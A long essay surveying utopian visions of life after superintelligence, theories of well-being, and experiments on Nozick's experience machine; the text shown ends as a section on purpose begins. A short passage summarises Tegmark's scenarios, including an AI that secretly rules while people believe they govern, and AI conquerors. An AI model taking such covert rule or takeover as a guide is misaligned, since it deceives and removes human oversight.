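# Utopias after superintelligence: would they be good for people?

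## What do the hopeful accounts of life after superintelligence describe?

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Most writing about it concerns the danger that its makers will lose control of it, or that a few of them will use it to rule everyone else. A smaller group of writers imagines that neither happens. In their accounts, the machines do what people want and end scarcity, disease and the need to work, and people can redesign their own bodies and minds. These writers include computer scientists, philosophers, novelists and, more recently, the heads of companies trying to build such machines. Even if the technology does everything they describe, the resulting world might not be good for people.

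Hopeful accounts are fewer and vaguer than warnings. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, opened an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom by remarking that there are many more vivid dystopias than utopias. The hopeful accounts also describe quite different futures. In some, the world improves and people stay roughly as they are. In others, people are remade, a machine governs, or nonhuman beings fill the future.

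### Superintelligence and the singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the founding argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one than any engineer could. That machine could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He favoured building it, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. But a last invention also leaves inventors with nothing to do, and later writers on utopia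 have spent much of their effort on this sadder implication.

The singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word for accelerating technological progress in general. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied it to superhuman intelligence and listed four routes there: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that becomes so together with its users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. In all but the first, people are part of the superhuman intelligence. Vinge expected the singularity within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

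Vinge argues for unpredictability by analogy. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads first. Minds that did this much faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals. Speed might not even be the main difference, since a dog's mind that ran very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. If Vinge is right, utopian writers have a problem, because nobody living before the singularity can describe life after it. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Hopeful writers either deny that the wall exists or accept it and describe only the general direction of change.

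Vinge described one good outcome, in which engineers build rules into the machine that make it a willing servant, with a thousand times its owner's abilities and able to grant every safe wish. He doubted this would happen, because he thought strict rules would make the machine weaker than competitors without them. If it did happen, the world would fill with benevolent gods, and Vinge added that one of his wishes might be to become one of them. Later writers are split in much the same way, with some hoping to live alongside superintelligent machines and others hoping to become superintelligent themselves.

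For decades this was a subject for futurists and their readers. Then the heads of AI laboratories began to describe superintelligence as their business. Sam Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started and that his company, OpenAI, was a superintelligence research company before anything else. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, for the first time in over a decade, he was looking past superintelligence to whatever comes after it.

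### A better world around much the same people

The most detailed picture of improved circumstances is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a rival laboratory. He prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He denies that Vinge's wall applies, at least to the five to ten years he describes. He argues that extra intelligence runs into other limits: cells grow at their own rate, experiments have to be done in sequence, data are limited, chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and laws and habits change slowly.

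Within those limits, Amodei still thinks powerful AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, which would compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He estimates that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, and some come decades late. Biologists knew for about 25 years that CRISPR was part of bacterial immunity before anyone realized it could edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent is holding such discoveries back.

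Amodei expects the results to include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The lifespan prediction has the weakest support. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. But he concedes that much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing ageing in adults. Drugs that already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent are better evidence, though they may not have the same effect in people.

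Even in Amodei's account, people change somewhat. He expects "biological freedom", or control over one's weight, appearance and reproduction, and he thinks neuroscience could let people spend more of their lives in moments of revelation, love or meditative peace. He leaves out uploading (copying or transferring a person's mind from a brain to a computer), which he considers possible in principle but too far off. His political hopes depend on a coalition of democracies taking the lead in AI and sharing the benefits with countries that join, and he is much less sure of this than of the medical advances. The blogger Zvi points out in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that a later essay by Amodei is about the dangers of AI.

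Amodei suggests people could fill their days with the things he does in his own free time, such as playing video games, swimming, walking and talking with friends. They could also spend years on a very difficult task, as people now do when they found a company or try to become a film actor, and he does not think it would matter much that an AI could do it better. He is more troubled by the economics. He thinks the present economy will stop making sense once AI is cheap and better at everything, and he offers only possible replacements, including a universal basic income and an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to humans by some rule derived from human values. The most detailed of the hopeful accounts therefore contains almost no detail on how people would make a living.

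Altman's account is more optimistic and less detailed. He expects that in the 2030s intelligence and energy will become abundant, robots will build more robots, and the price of intelligence will fall towards the price of electricity. People will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. In response to Vinge's wall, he says that the curve of progress looks vertical only to someone looking ahead, and that people living through it will find each step manageable. He acknowledges that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but thinks new ones will replace them because people care about what other people do and care very little about machines. He says a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs, and he hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look even more fake to us while feeling important to the people who do them. He wants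 access to superintelligence to be cheap and widespread, with users free to do as they like within broad bounds set by society. He leaves the question of how society would set those bounds to a conversation that has not yet started.

### Different people

Altman mentions in passing that some people will probably "plug in" to brain–computer interfaces. Such enhancement is central for transhumanists, who think people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits. Bostrom has argued that it could be good for human beings to become posthuman, which means having at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach.

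The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the singularity, with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected AI to reach the human level around 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, adds a stage in the late 2030s, when tiny robots would circulate in the bloodstream to repair the body and carry signals. Readers of Kurzweil disagree about what happens in 2045. According to Fortune, humans and computers would essentially merge. According to critics in Communications of the ACM, the 2005 book forecast the replacement of humanity, and Kurzweil revised this to a friendlier merger in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Fortune's account is more accurate, since the 2005 book already described a merger of human thought with technology. The difference matters because a merger would leave somebody to enjoy the result.

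In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed that humanity use genetic engineering and other biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. The obvious objection is that creatures need pain to avoid injuries such as burns. Pearce replies that they need only a difference between better and worse feelings, and that even the worst could still be pleasant. A burnt hand would reduce well-being enough to make a person pull away, but would not cause agony. The plan does not strictly need superintelligence, but it does need a far better understanding of the genetics of mood than we have now, which is the sort of thing that Amodei's powerful AI would supply.

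Bostrom (2008) combined these ambitions in *Letter from Utopia*. In this fictional letter, a possible future self writes to a present-day reader and urges three transformations. The first is to secure life by defeating ageing and disease, and in time moving the mind to something more durable than flesh. The second is to expand cognition, both general intelligence and special faculties, since there may be things as good as music for which humans lack the ear. The third is to elevate well-being by removing misery and raising the ceiling of joy. The writer acknowledges Vinge's wall, saying that the reader's best moment is to utopia as the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the actual sun, but adds that the change can be as gradual as growing from baby to adult. The writer also warns that all emotions have a function, so carelessly weeding them out may ruin the soil, and that the reader should go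 easy on "paradise-engineering" until wise enough to do it properly. The letter hardly discusses politics, and its writer says that utopia is not a form of social organisation.

### A different ruler, or different inhabitants

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark laid out twelve futures that differ mainly in who holds power over whom. IEEE Spectrum described them as running from utopias to extinction events. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In the libertarian utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace thanks to property rights. Under the benevolent dictator, an AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve.

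The egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence because, according to Innovation Vista's summary, nobody has an incentive to build one. Tegmark's "protector god" looks after human happiness while staying hidden, and intervenes rarely enough that people feel in charge of their own affairs. His "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that humans confine and put to work. The "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose only task is to prevent anyone from building another. In "descendants", machines gently replace humanity, as children succeed their parents. Few readers would call the other five scenarios hopeful: AI conquerors, an AI that keeps some humans as if in a zoo, a human surveillance state that bans the research, a return to pre-industrial life, and self-destruction before superintelligence arrives.

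S. M. Sohn's *The Last AI of Humanity* (2024) describes a more gradual path to machine government. Automation spreads from office assistants to whole companies and then to the state, food and energy become almost free, and organisations run with no people in them. Critics in Communications of the ACM regard this as a plausible path to subjugation by uncaring machines. They point to today's automated customer service, which allows no exceptions and gives callers no way to ask for one. That is a good complaint about present machines but a weaker one about a superintelligence, which could handle exceptions easily, so the objection rests mainly on the critics' further claim that no machine can care about anyone. I. J. Good had a maxim for beings in the ruler's position, which Vinge paraphrases: treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors. Vinge liked it but admitted that he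 could not easily say what the superior would gain by following it.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to outgrow their makers and inherit the world. He viewed this roughly as a parent views a child's success. Humans who did not want to fall behind could upload their minds to computers. In the operation he described, a robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time and writes a program that imitates each layer. The patient compares the imitation with the original, and if they feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer. A mind that runs on a computer is called a digital mind, whether it was uploaded from a brain or built from scratch. Moravec's future may contain many digital minds and hardly anyone whom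 a present-day reader would recognise as a person.

| Vision | What changes | Who decides | What people do all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Disease, poverty, length of life | Democracies; each person over their own body | Friends, games, sport, hard projects of their own choosing |
| Altman | Intelligence and energy become abundant | Users, within bounds that society sets | Family, games, lakes, jobs that would look fake today |
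| Kurzweil | Human minds merge with machines | Each person who takes up the technology | Learn and create with enlarged minds |
| Pearce | The capacity to suffer | Largely parents, who choose their children's genes | Much what they do now, without misery |
| Bostrom, in the letter | Lifespan, cognition and mood | Left open | Have experiences that no present human could have |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | The ruler | The AI | Whatever the rules allow |
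| Tegmark's protector god | The ruler, unseen | The AI, while people believe that they do | Run their own affairs, or so it seems to them |
| Moravec | The inhabitants | The machines, in the end | Upload, or make way |

### Bostrom's layers of utopia

The last column has little detail in nearly every row, and Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a book about the question it covers. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence has arrived safely, that people use it well, and that civilisation has reached technological maturity, meaning that nearly every physically possible technology is available. An article on the book in The Independent puts this anywhere from years to millennia away. Bostrom says he chose such an extreme case deliberately. He compares the thought experiment to a particle accelerator because it creates conditions not found in ordinary life, in this case to show what human values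 consist of.

He arranges utopias in five layers, each of which removes another reason for effort. The outermost is a utopia of governance and culture, where laws and manners improve but material limits remain. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for The Times of Israel, gives feminist and Marxist utopias as examples. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that most older utopian writing stops about there, with societies that still face sickness and scarcity but handle them decently. The next layer is the post-scarcity utopia, which has plenty for everyone, though people may still have to produce it. In the post-work utopia, machines produce everything.

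Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for losing one's job to a machine in such a world, and he does not find it very worrying. According to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's remedy is a culture of leisure that teaches people to care about art, sport, nature, food, conversation and spiritual life, and he cites historical precedents for it. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive.

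The fourth layer is the post-instrumental utopia, where no practical end requires human effort. In a post-work utopia, a person with no job still has reasons to go running or study Spanish, because nobody else can get fit or learn Spanish for them. Bostrom imagines technology that removes those reasons too. Nanobots condition the body overnight, and an AI edits the brain so that the person knows Spanish by morning. This is deep redundancy, and most of the book is about whether a life could have a purpose under it.

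The fifth layer is the "plastic" utopia, where people can redesign human nature itself. They can adjust their boredom, their restlessness and their wish to be needed. This offers a cure for any complaint about the earlier layers, but it also means that human likes and dislikes are no longer a fixed standard for judging the utopia.

The layers are ordered by depth, and they need not arrive in that order. Pearce's programme would alter human feeling while jobs and shortages still existed, which puts part of the fifth layer before the second. Amodei and Altman describe the second layer and look ahead to the third, and both accounts still include a good deal of striving. Kurzweil, and Bostrom in his letter, begin at the fifth.

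Arena Magazine's reviewer objected that *Deep Utopia* covers only how humans would fare. The reviewer argued that anyone who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to, so its inhabitants would mostly be non-biological minds and other new kinds of being. The book's author did, however, have such beings in mind sixteen years earlier.

### Good for whom?

The *Letter from Utopia* claims to speak for possible future selves of people now alive, possible children who have not been born, and artificial persons whom humans might one day build. A future could go well for one of these groups and badly for another, so whether it would go well is a separate question for each of the three.

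Whether the future would be good for people alive now depends partly on the transition, including who loses a livelihood and who dies a year before the cure. It also depends on how much people would change, because they benefit only if they are still the same people afterward. The letter-writer tells the reader that they are related as flower and seed, but a reader might reasonably wonder whether a being who has read every library in an instant, and who has no word for its own feelings, is still the same person.

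The distaste people now feel for a future way of life is weak evidence about whether it would be good for those living it. Altman's farmer may despise office work, but the office worker may still have a good life. Amodei makes the same point with hunter-gatherers, who might have thought life meaningless without the hunt. Both examples assume that human nature stays roughly fixed, though. In a plastic utopia, where human nature can be changed, someone could have designed the inhabitants to find their lives satisfying, which would make their satisfaction weaker evidence that their lives are good.

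If we ask whether a future would be good whoever lives in it, it makes no difference in itself whether the inhabitants are human. Moravec's future might be splendid if his robots have rich and happy lives, even though the last humans get nothing from it but pride in their heirs. The letter-writer's plea to the reader, "help us come into existence", relies on the same idea when it is made for people not yet born and minds not yet built. Someone who never exists cannot miss anything, so the plea has force on their behalf only if adding good lives to the world is worth doing for its own sake, or if bringing someone into a good life benefits them. Philosophers have long disagreed about both.

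## What would make such a life good for the person living it?

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life good for the person living it, rather than what makes it admirable or useful to others. Philosophers have developed three main kinds.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad in itself. Everything else matters through its effect on how life feels. For a hedonist, winning a Nobel Prize improves the winner's life only because it causes pleasure or something similar, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Hedonism is the best-known mental-state theory. On such theories, something can help or harm people only if it affects their consciousness.

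Preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Most wants are about the world rather than one's own feelings. A woman who wants her husband to be faithful does not have what she wants if he only seems faithful, however happy she is. Some preference theorists count only the wants a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure.

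For people alive today, the choice of theory rarely matters. Friendship, for example, is good for people on all three theories, because it is pleasant, nearly everyone wants it, and it is on almost every list of what makes a life good. The theories overlap like this because humans evolved to mostly enjoy getting what they want, and to mostly want things like company, competence and some understanding of what is going on. Anyone who can edit minds can undo this overlap. Pearce's programme would raise people's pleasure without giving them more friends, and people in Bostrom's plastic utopia could change their desires to fit whatever they already had.

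### Bliss against a life of trying

Suppose two beings live equally long lives in a world of plenty. Engineers built one to feel permanent bliss. It knows nothing, has no friends, and wants only for the feeling to continue. The other is a woman who writes plays. Two fail and the third is good. She slowly learns Icelandic. She loses a friend over a quarrel, and they reconcile four years later.

A hedonist has to say that the blissful being has by far the better life, since its designers can set its pleasure as high as they like. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid verdicts like this by ranking some pleasures above others, and he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. But a hedonist who ranks pleasures still has to say how much of a lower pleasure makes up for an hour of a higher one, and the blissful being has an enormous amount of the lower kind.

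The preference theorist's verdict depends on how one does the sums. If the score is the share of wants that come true, the blissful being gets full marks and the playwright does not. If the score is the total, with more weight for stronger wants, she may come out ahead, because she wants a great many things and gets a lot of them. Her lead isn't safe, though. The engineers could give the being a million intense desires, each for bliss at one particular moment, and grant them all. Counting only informed wants helps less than one might hope. A version of the being that understood friendship well enough to want it would have quite a different mind, and it is unclear why that mind's wishes should settle what is good for the one that exists. (A similar doubt arises about people who approve of a change only after it has altered their minds.)

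Most readers probably think the playwright has the better life, and an objective-list theorist can agree, because that life contains knowledge, friendship and achievement. But pleasure is normally on the list too. If more pleasure always adds value, enough bliss will outweigh any amount of achievement, so the theorist has to limit what pleasure can contribute or hold that a good life needs some of everything. A harder problem is that the being cannot want friends, would get nothing from them and does not feel the lack. The theorist has to explain why the lack is bad *for the being*, and not just sad for others to see. This problem is less serious if the playwright is considering becoming such a being, since she would be giving up friends she has and cares about.

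Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a world in which every sentient creature is plugged into a machine that supplies constant, heroin-like pleasure, with no virtual world attached. Only 5.3 percent said that this is a good future that we should desire to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises fair doubts about this result. People may have imagined that they would be bored, though the scenario rules that out, or they may have recoiled from the resemblance to heroin. Because the question concerned everyone at once, they may also have judged whether the world was morally good more than whether life in it was good for each creature. Hedonists still have to explain away nearly all of the participants' answers.

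Mistakes about well-being would do more harm in such a world than they do now, because a designer with the wrong theory could repeat the mistake in billions of minds. The philosopher MacAskill (2025) warns in *Better Futures* that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what was possible.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, gave philosophers a test case for hedonism. He imagined a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience one likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while one floats in a tank with electrodes attached. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while inside they believe the events are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. In a 1989 version, customers choose for life and can use a random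 setting for surprises.

Nozick expected readers to refuse, and for decades philosophers treated the refusal as fatal to hedonism. Dan Weijers, a philosopher at the University of Waikato, collected twenty-eight scholars who had written that it was. In steps, partly following Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, the argument is this:

1. Life in the machine feels better than life outside it.
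2. If how a life feels is all that matters to well-being, then people who consider only their own good should plug in.
3. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
4. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
5. The best explanation of its mattering for its own sake to so many people is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
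6. So something besides how a life feels is good for people, and hedonism is false.

Premises 4 and 5 are both claims about the best explanation, so a better explanation would refute them. They have to take this form because most people can value something that isn't valuable. For example, most people want to be rich, but that doesn't mean a contented monk has made a mistake.

If the argument works, it refutes every mental-state theory, not only hedonism. Preference theories usually avoid the objection, because most people want a real life and would not get one in the tank. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether they avoid it so easily. One difficulty is that a minority of people would like to plug in. A simple preference theory implies that these people are better off in the tank, which most people who refuse would deny. Nozick's own view was closer to objective-list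 theories. He wrote that connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the experience machine. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", not brave, kind or witty. And they want to be open to something deeper than a world made by human beings. He then imagined other machines to meet these objections. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would bring about any result you would have produced in the world. These machines were more or less jokes in 1974, but they would be consumer goods at technological maturity. The plastic utopia includes the first, and a superintelligence could serve as the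 second. Nozick thought the disturbing thing about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us".

### What people choose when somebody asks them

When Weijers gave Nozick's original story to seventy-nine students, 16 percent said they would plug in, so premise 3 holds for the story as Nozick told it. But some of the refusals provide little evidence about the value of reality. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story excludes, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Some cited responsibilities to others, and 9 percent of the refusers thought that coming out every two years would be depressing.

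In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) asked readers whether they would leave an experience machine, rather than whether they would enter one, a reversal that Adam Kolber had proposed in 1994. Readers imagine a visitor telling them that their brains were plugged into the machine by mistake and that a computer program produced everything they have ever experienced. They can stay connected and forget the conversation, or return to their real life. One group heard nothing about that life. A second group heard that they were inmates of a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

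The participants were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose to go back, compared with 50 percent of the Monaco group and 13 percent of the prison group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13 percent, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was, since almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The groups were also small. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, puts them at twenty-four students each, so the gap between 54 and 50 percent is one student. In a follow-up, De Brigard warned participants that life outside was "not at all like" the life they knew, and 59 percent chose to stay, according to Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*.

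De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) reviews some of the plentiful evidence for it from outside philosophy. Researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap for free, and only about a tenth did. Electricity customers also mostly preferred to keep the service they had, whether it was reliable and expensive or cheap and unreliable. The status quo is reality in Nozick's story and the machine in De Brigard's, so the bias would push people in opposite directions.

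The Monaco group is the most interesting because hedonism and the love of reality both seem to favour leaving. Life outside would be real and, on most people's assumptions, more fun, yet half stayed. So people must care about something besides pleasure and reality in these choices. Wanting to keep one's present life need not be a bias, though. Someone who leaves the machine loses everyone they have known, or think they have known, and declining Monaco for a sister's sake may be rational. Basil Smith raised this point about relationships in 2011.

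Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to build a fairer scenario. A stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching back and forth without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other permanently, and he will not remember choosing. Life in the machine includes tough situations, grief and the feeling of making one's own decisions. Readers are told that the machine always works and that they should ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society. They then say what is best for Boris to do "for himself". Of eighty-two people, 54.5 percent chose the machine.

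That is a rise of nearly forty percentage points over Nozick's original. Weijers also tested versions in between, which show where the rise came from. The largest part, about sixteen points, came from removing distractions from the story while still asking readers about themselves. Asking about a stranger added twelve points, and giving the stranger a past split between machine and reality added another twelve. Only this last change directly targets status quo bias. But people may feel less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own, so status quo bias probably also explains some of the effect of asking about a stranger. By this estimate, it explains between a third and three-fifths of the total rise.

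Weijers concluded that his less biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the scenario could not have provided such evidence, because Boris's machine life is much more enjoyable than his real one. Someone can think that reality is good for Boris but that a great deal of pleasure is better. Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which the two lives are equally happy, and 73 chose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine seem to have ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine was safer or more pleasant.

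Rowland's result is less decisive than it looks, because Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality. Even a reader who is 95 percent sure of hedonism should choose reality, in case it has some value. Rowland also didn't offer the answer a convinced hedonist would give, that the choice makes no difference. He replies that participants had to explain their answers, that most wrote of reality as mattering in itself, and that only one of the seventy-three said it made no difference. This answers the objection about the missing option fairly well, but not the first objection, because people might choose reality even if they thought it was worth almost nothing. The study shows that few people are certain that reality has no value.

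Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) changed the machine into a pill. In their short version of Nozick's story, 29 percent accepted the machine, while 53 percent accepted an "experience pill" with a similar promise of pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Someone who takes it still has their own job, their own children and true beliefs about both, but gives up having feelings that fit their circumstances. The higher figure for the pill therefore need not mean that people had only objected to the tank and the electrodes. It is also what one would expect if many people care about contact with reality and care less about whether their feelings fit their circumstances. The result gives weak support to premise 4 and is encouraging for Pearce, who proposes a pill rather than a tank.

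Training in philosophy does not seem to prevent these effects. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across different versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople had failed to imagine the story as told.

In a later experiment, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine built for one person, with enhanced versions of all their favourite people inside, and 42 percent said yes. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would never be in touch again, and 68 percent said yes. For many people, then, a good part of the value of reality is that other people are in it. Valuing real people counts against hedonism as much as valuing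 reality itself does, because the enhanced friends would give at least as much pleasure as the real ones.

All this weakens Nozick's argument as a proof. The majority in premise 3 shrinks or disappears when the wording changes, and premise 4 has rival explanations, including status quo bias and attachment to particular people. But the experiments give hedonism little positive support, because the people who choose the machine are nearly always choosing a large gain in pleasure, which people can value without being hedonists.

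### A private world for everyone

At least one person in the industry seems to want what Weijers's second question describes. Holly Elmore, a prominent critic of current AI research, says an engineer at Anthropic told her that most interactions after the singularity would be simulated. Each person would have a private world like the one in *The Matrix*, in which versions of people they know would want whatever the user wants. This is one critic's account of one engineer's opinion, and Amodei, who runs the company, writes of people walking and talking with their friends. But the proposal has an attraction, since nobody would have to compromise.

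Hedonists, who judge a life by how pleasant it is, should consider this one very good. On a preference theory, a life goes well when people get what they want, and someone who wants her actual brother to forgive her doesn't get that from a copy of him. Objective-list theories usually count friendship as a good in itself, and these worlds offer little of it unless the copies are conscious. If they are conscious, somebody has created millions of people to be agreeable, which raises a separate ethical concern.

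The best defence of such worlds comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual reality is genuine reality. He starts from the idea that physics describes how things relate to one another and what they do, but not what they are in themselves. Fundamentally, then, we know only the structure of a table. A computer running a good enough simulation contains the same structure, so Chalmers concludes that a virtual table is also a real object, made of bits, with real effects on other virtual objects and on the user. Billon (2023), in *The psychopathology of everyday metaphysics*, reads this as accepting an uncomfortable conclusion, that the ordinary world is less solidly real than we thought and virtual worlds are real enough. Chalmers observes that "physical reality is coming to look a lot like virtual reality right now", but he does not conclude that physical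 reality is therefore unreal.

He also thinks that Nozick's machine is a poor model of virtual life. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* quotes him as saying that in an interactive world "you make real choices rather than simply living out a script". This answers a good part of Nozick's case, because a person who makes choices in a virtual world is doing something, and can be brave or mean in doing it. Nozick's remaining complaint, that the machine confines people to a man-made reality, still applies, but it also applies to some extent to a largely man-made place such as Manhattan.

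Chalmers's defence works best for virtual tables, which can do what tables do, at least for virtual cups. A virtual friend with no mind cannot care whether you turn up, which is part of being a friend. So a lot depends on whether other conscious people share the simulation, whether the user knows that it is virtual, and how wrong the user is about life outside. Someone who knowingly spends her days in a virtual city with her real friends has lost rather little. Nozick objected even to shared illusions, though less than to solitary ones, but she is under no illusion. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, cites people who find meaning and fulfilment in the online world Second Life. Since its other residents are people, this is some evidence for shared virtual worlds but hardly any for private ones.

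### Would anyone be thinking in there?

One essayist has argued that the people inside the engineer's private worlds would eventually have no thoughts or experiences.

The argument begins with Descartes, who imagined an evil demon that deceives him about everything. Suppose the demon has only just created him in an empty void, with false memories and the appearance of a fire and a bedroom. He seems to have many beliefs, all of them false, and the sceptic asks how we know that we are not in the same position. One reply, which the essayist associates with the philosopher James Conant, is that such a being has no beliefs. To be wrong about a fire, it must be able to think about fires, and it is too cut off from the world to do that, so it is no more mistaken than a drop of water.

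This reply needs a theory of how thoughts get their content (what they are about), and the essayist offers two. Robert Brandom holds that having a belief means having a place in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. If I say that a shirt is olive, I commit myself to its being green and lose the right to call it red, and other people can hold me to that. On this view, I would have no beliefs if there were nobody to hold me to anything. John McDowell holds that thought depends on successful perception and action. A creature can misperceive only if it can perceive, and it can perceive only as part of coping more or less competently with its surroundings, as a frog does when it catches flies and avoids being eaten.

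In a world that grants a person's every wish, nobody corrects her or asks her to justify herself, so on Brandom's account she drops out of the practice on which belief depends. Nothing resists her either, so on McDowell's account she has no environment to cope with, only something like a dream. If either philosopher is right, and a being in the demon's void has no thoughts, then in time she will have none either, and there will be no subject left to be bored, deceived or lonely.

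The essayist presents this conclusion as conditional. Anyone who accepts the theories of content should worry about these worlds, but someone who finds it absurd that the people in them would be mindless has a reason to reject the theories, or at least this use of them. The essayist leans towards worrying, though readers could reject the argument at several earlier steps.

The argument applies only to worlds that people never leave and that grant their every wish. It doesn't apply to someone who comes out for dinner with her family, or to someone whose private world contains a mountain she may fail to climb, and many people would choose a world with such a challenge. Even a world that grants every wish probably wouldn't remove all correction. If she asks for the house by the lake and gets the wrong lake, she will say so, and there is then a right and a wrong way to interpret her words. To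 avoid even this, the machine would have to grant wishes before she had formed them.

The essayist can answer that if a simulated mountain counts as an environment, then perhaps the demon's bedroom does too, and the reply to the sceptic no longer works. But the mountain stays where it is when she looks away and responds in regular ways to what she does, while the being in the void has existed for a few moments and has never done anything. One could reject the essayist's conclusion and hold that the first situation supports thought and the second does not. The reply would then fail against a sceptic who asks about a lifelong, orderly simulation. Chalmers has another answer to that sceptic, which is that the people in such a simulation have mostly true beliefs about a world made of bits.

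People who move into a simulation also bring their past with them. McDowell allowed that a brain in a vat might be a different case if it once had a body, since memory could give its thoughts "a tenuous foothold". Dreams seem to be about things, even though the dreamer is cut off from the world for the night. The essayist replies that stays in a simulation would last far longer than any dream, and that many of the inhabitants would be new beings with no past outside. The reply is reasonable, but it means the argument is much stronger for minds created inside indulgent worlds than for anyone now alive.

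The most doubtful premise is the one about brains. On both theories, two brains could be exactly alike inside but only one of them could be thinking, because their surroundings or histories differ. Many philosophers accept that surroundings affect what a thought is about, but far fewer accept that surroundings decide whether there is any thinking at all. People who hope to upload their minds generally believe that the right internal activity is enough for a mind, and if they are right, the premise is false and the argument fails.

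It also assumes that having a mind is only a matter of representing things. If some feelings, such as a plain glow of pleasure, are not about anything, they might remain after thought had gone. The person in the private world would then have become the blissful being without knowledge or friends. A hedonist could still call her life excellent, though a preference theorist would find that she had no wants left to satisfy.

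## Could life have a purpose if machines did everything better?

Suppose a woman chooses not to live in a private world, keeps her real friends and surroundings, and decides to climb Everest. She trains for a year, learns to judge snow and sets out with two companions. At technological maturity, she could have asked a machine to teleport her to the summit that afternoon. The example comes from Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia*. It is a good test case because the machine could give her nearly every result of the climb, including the view and stronger legs, so any reason she still has to climb must lie mostly in the climbing itself.

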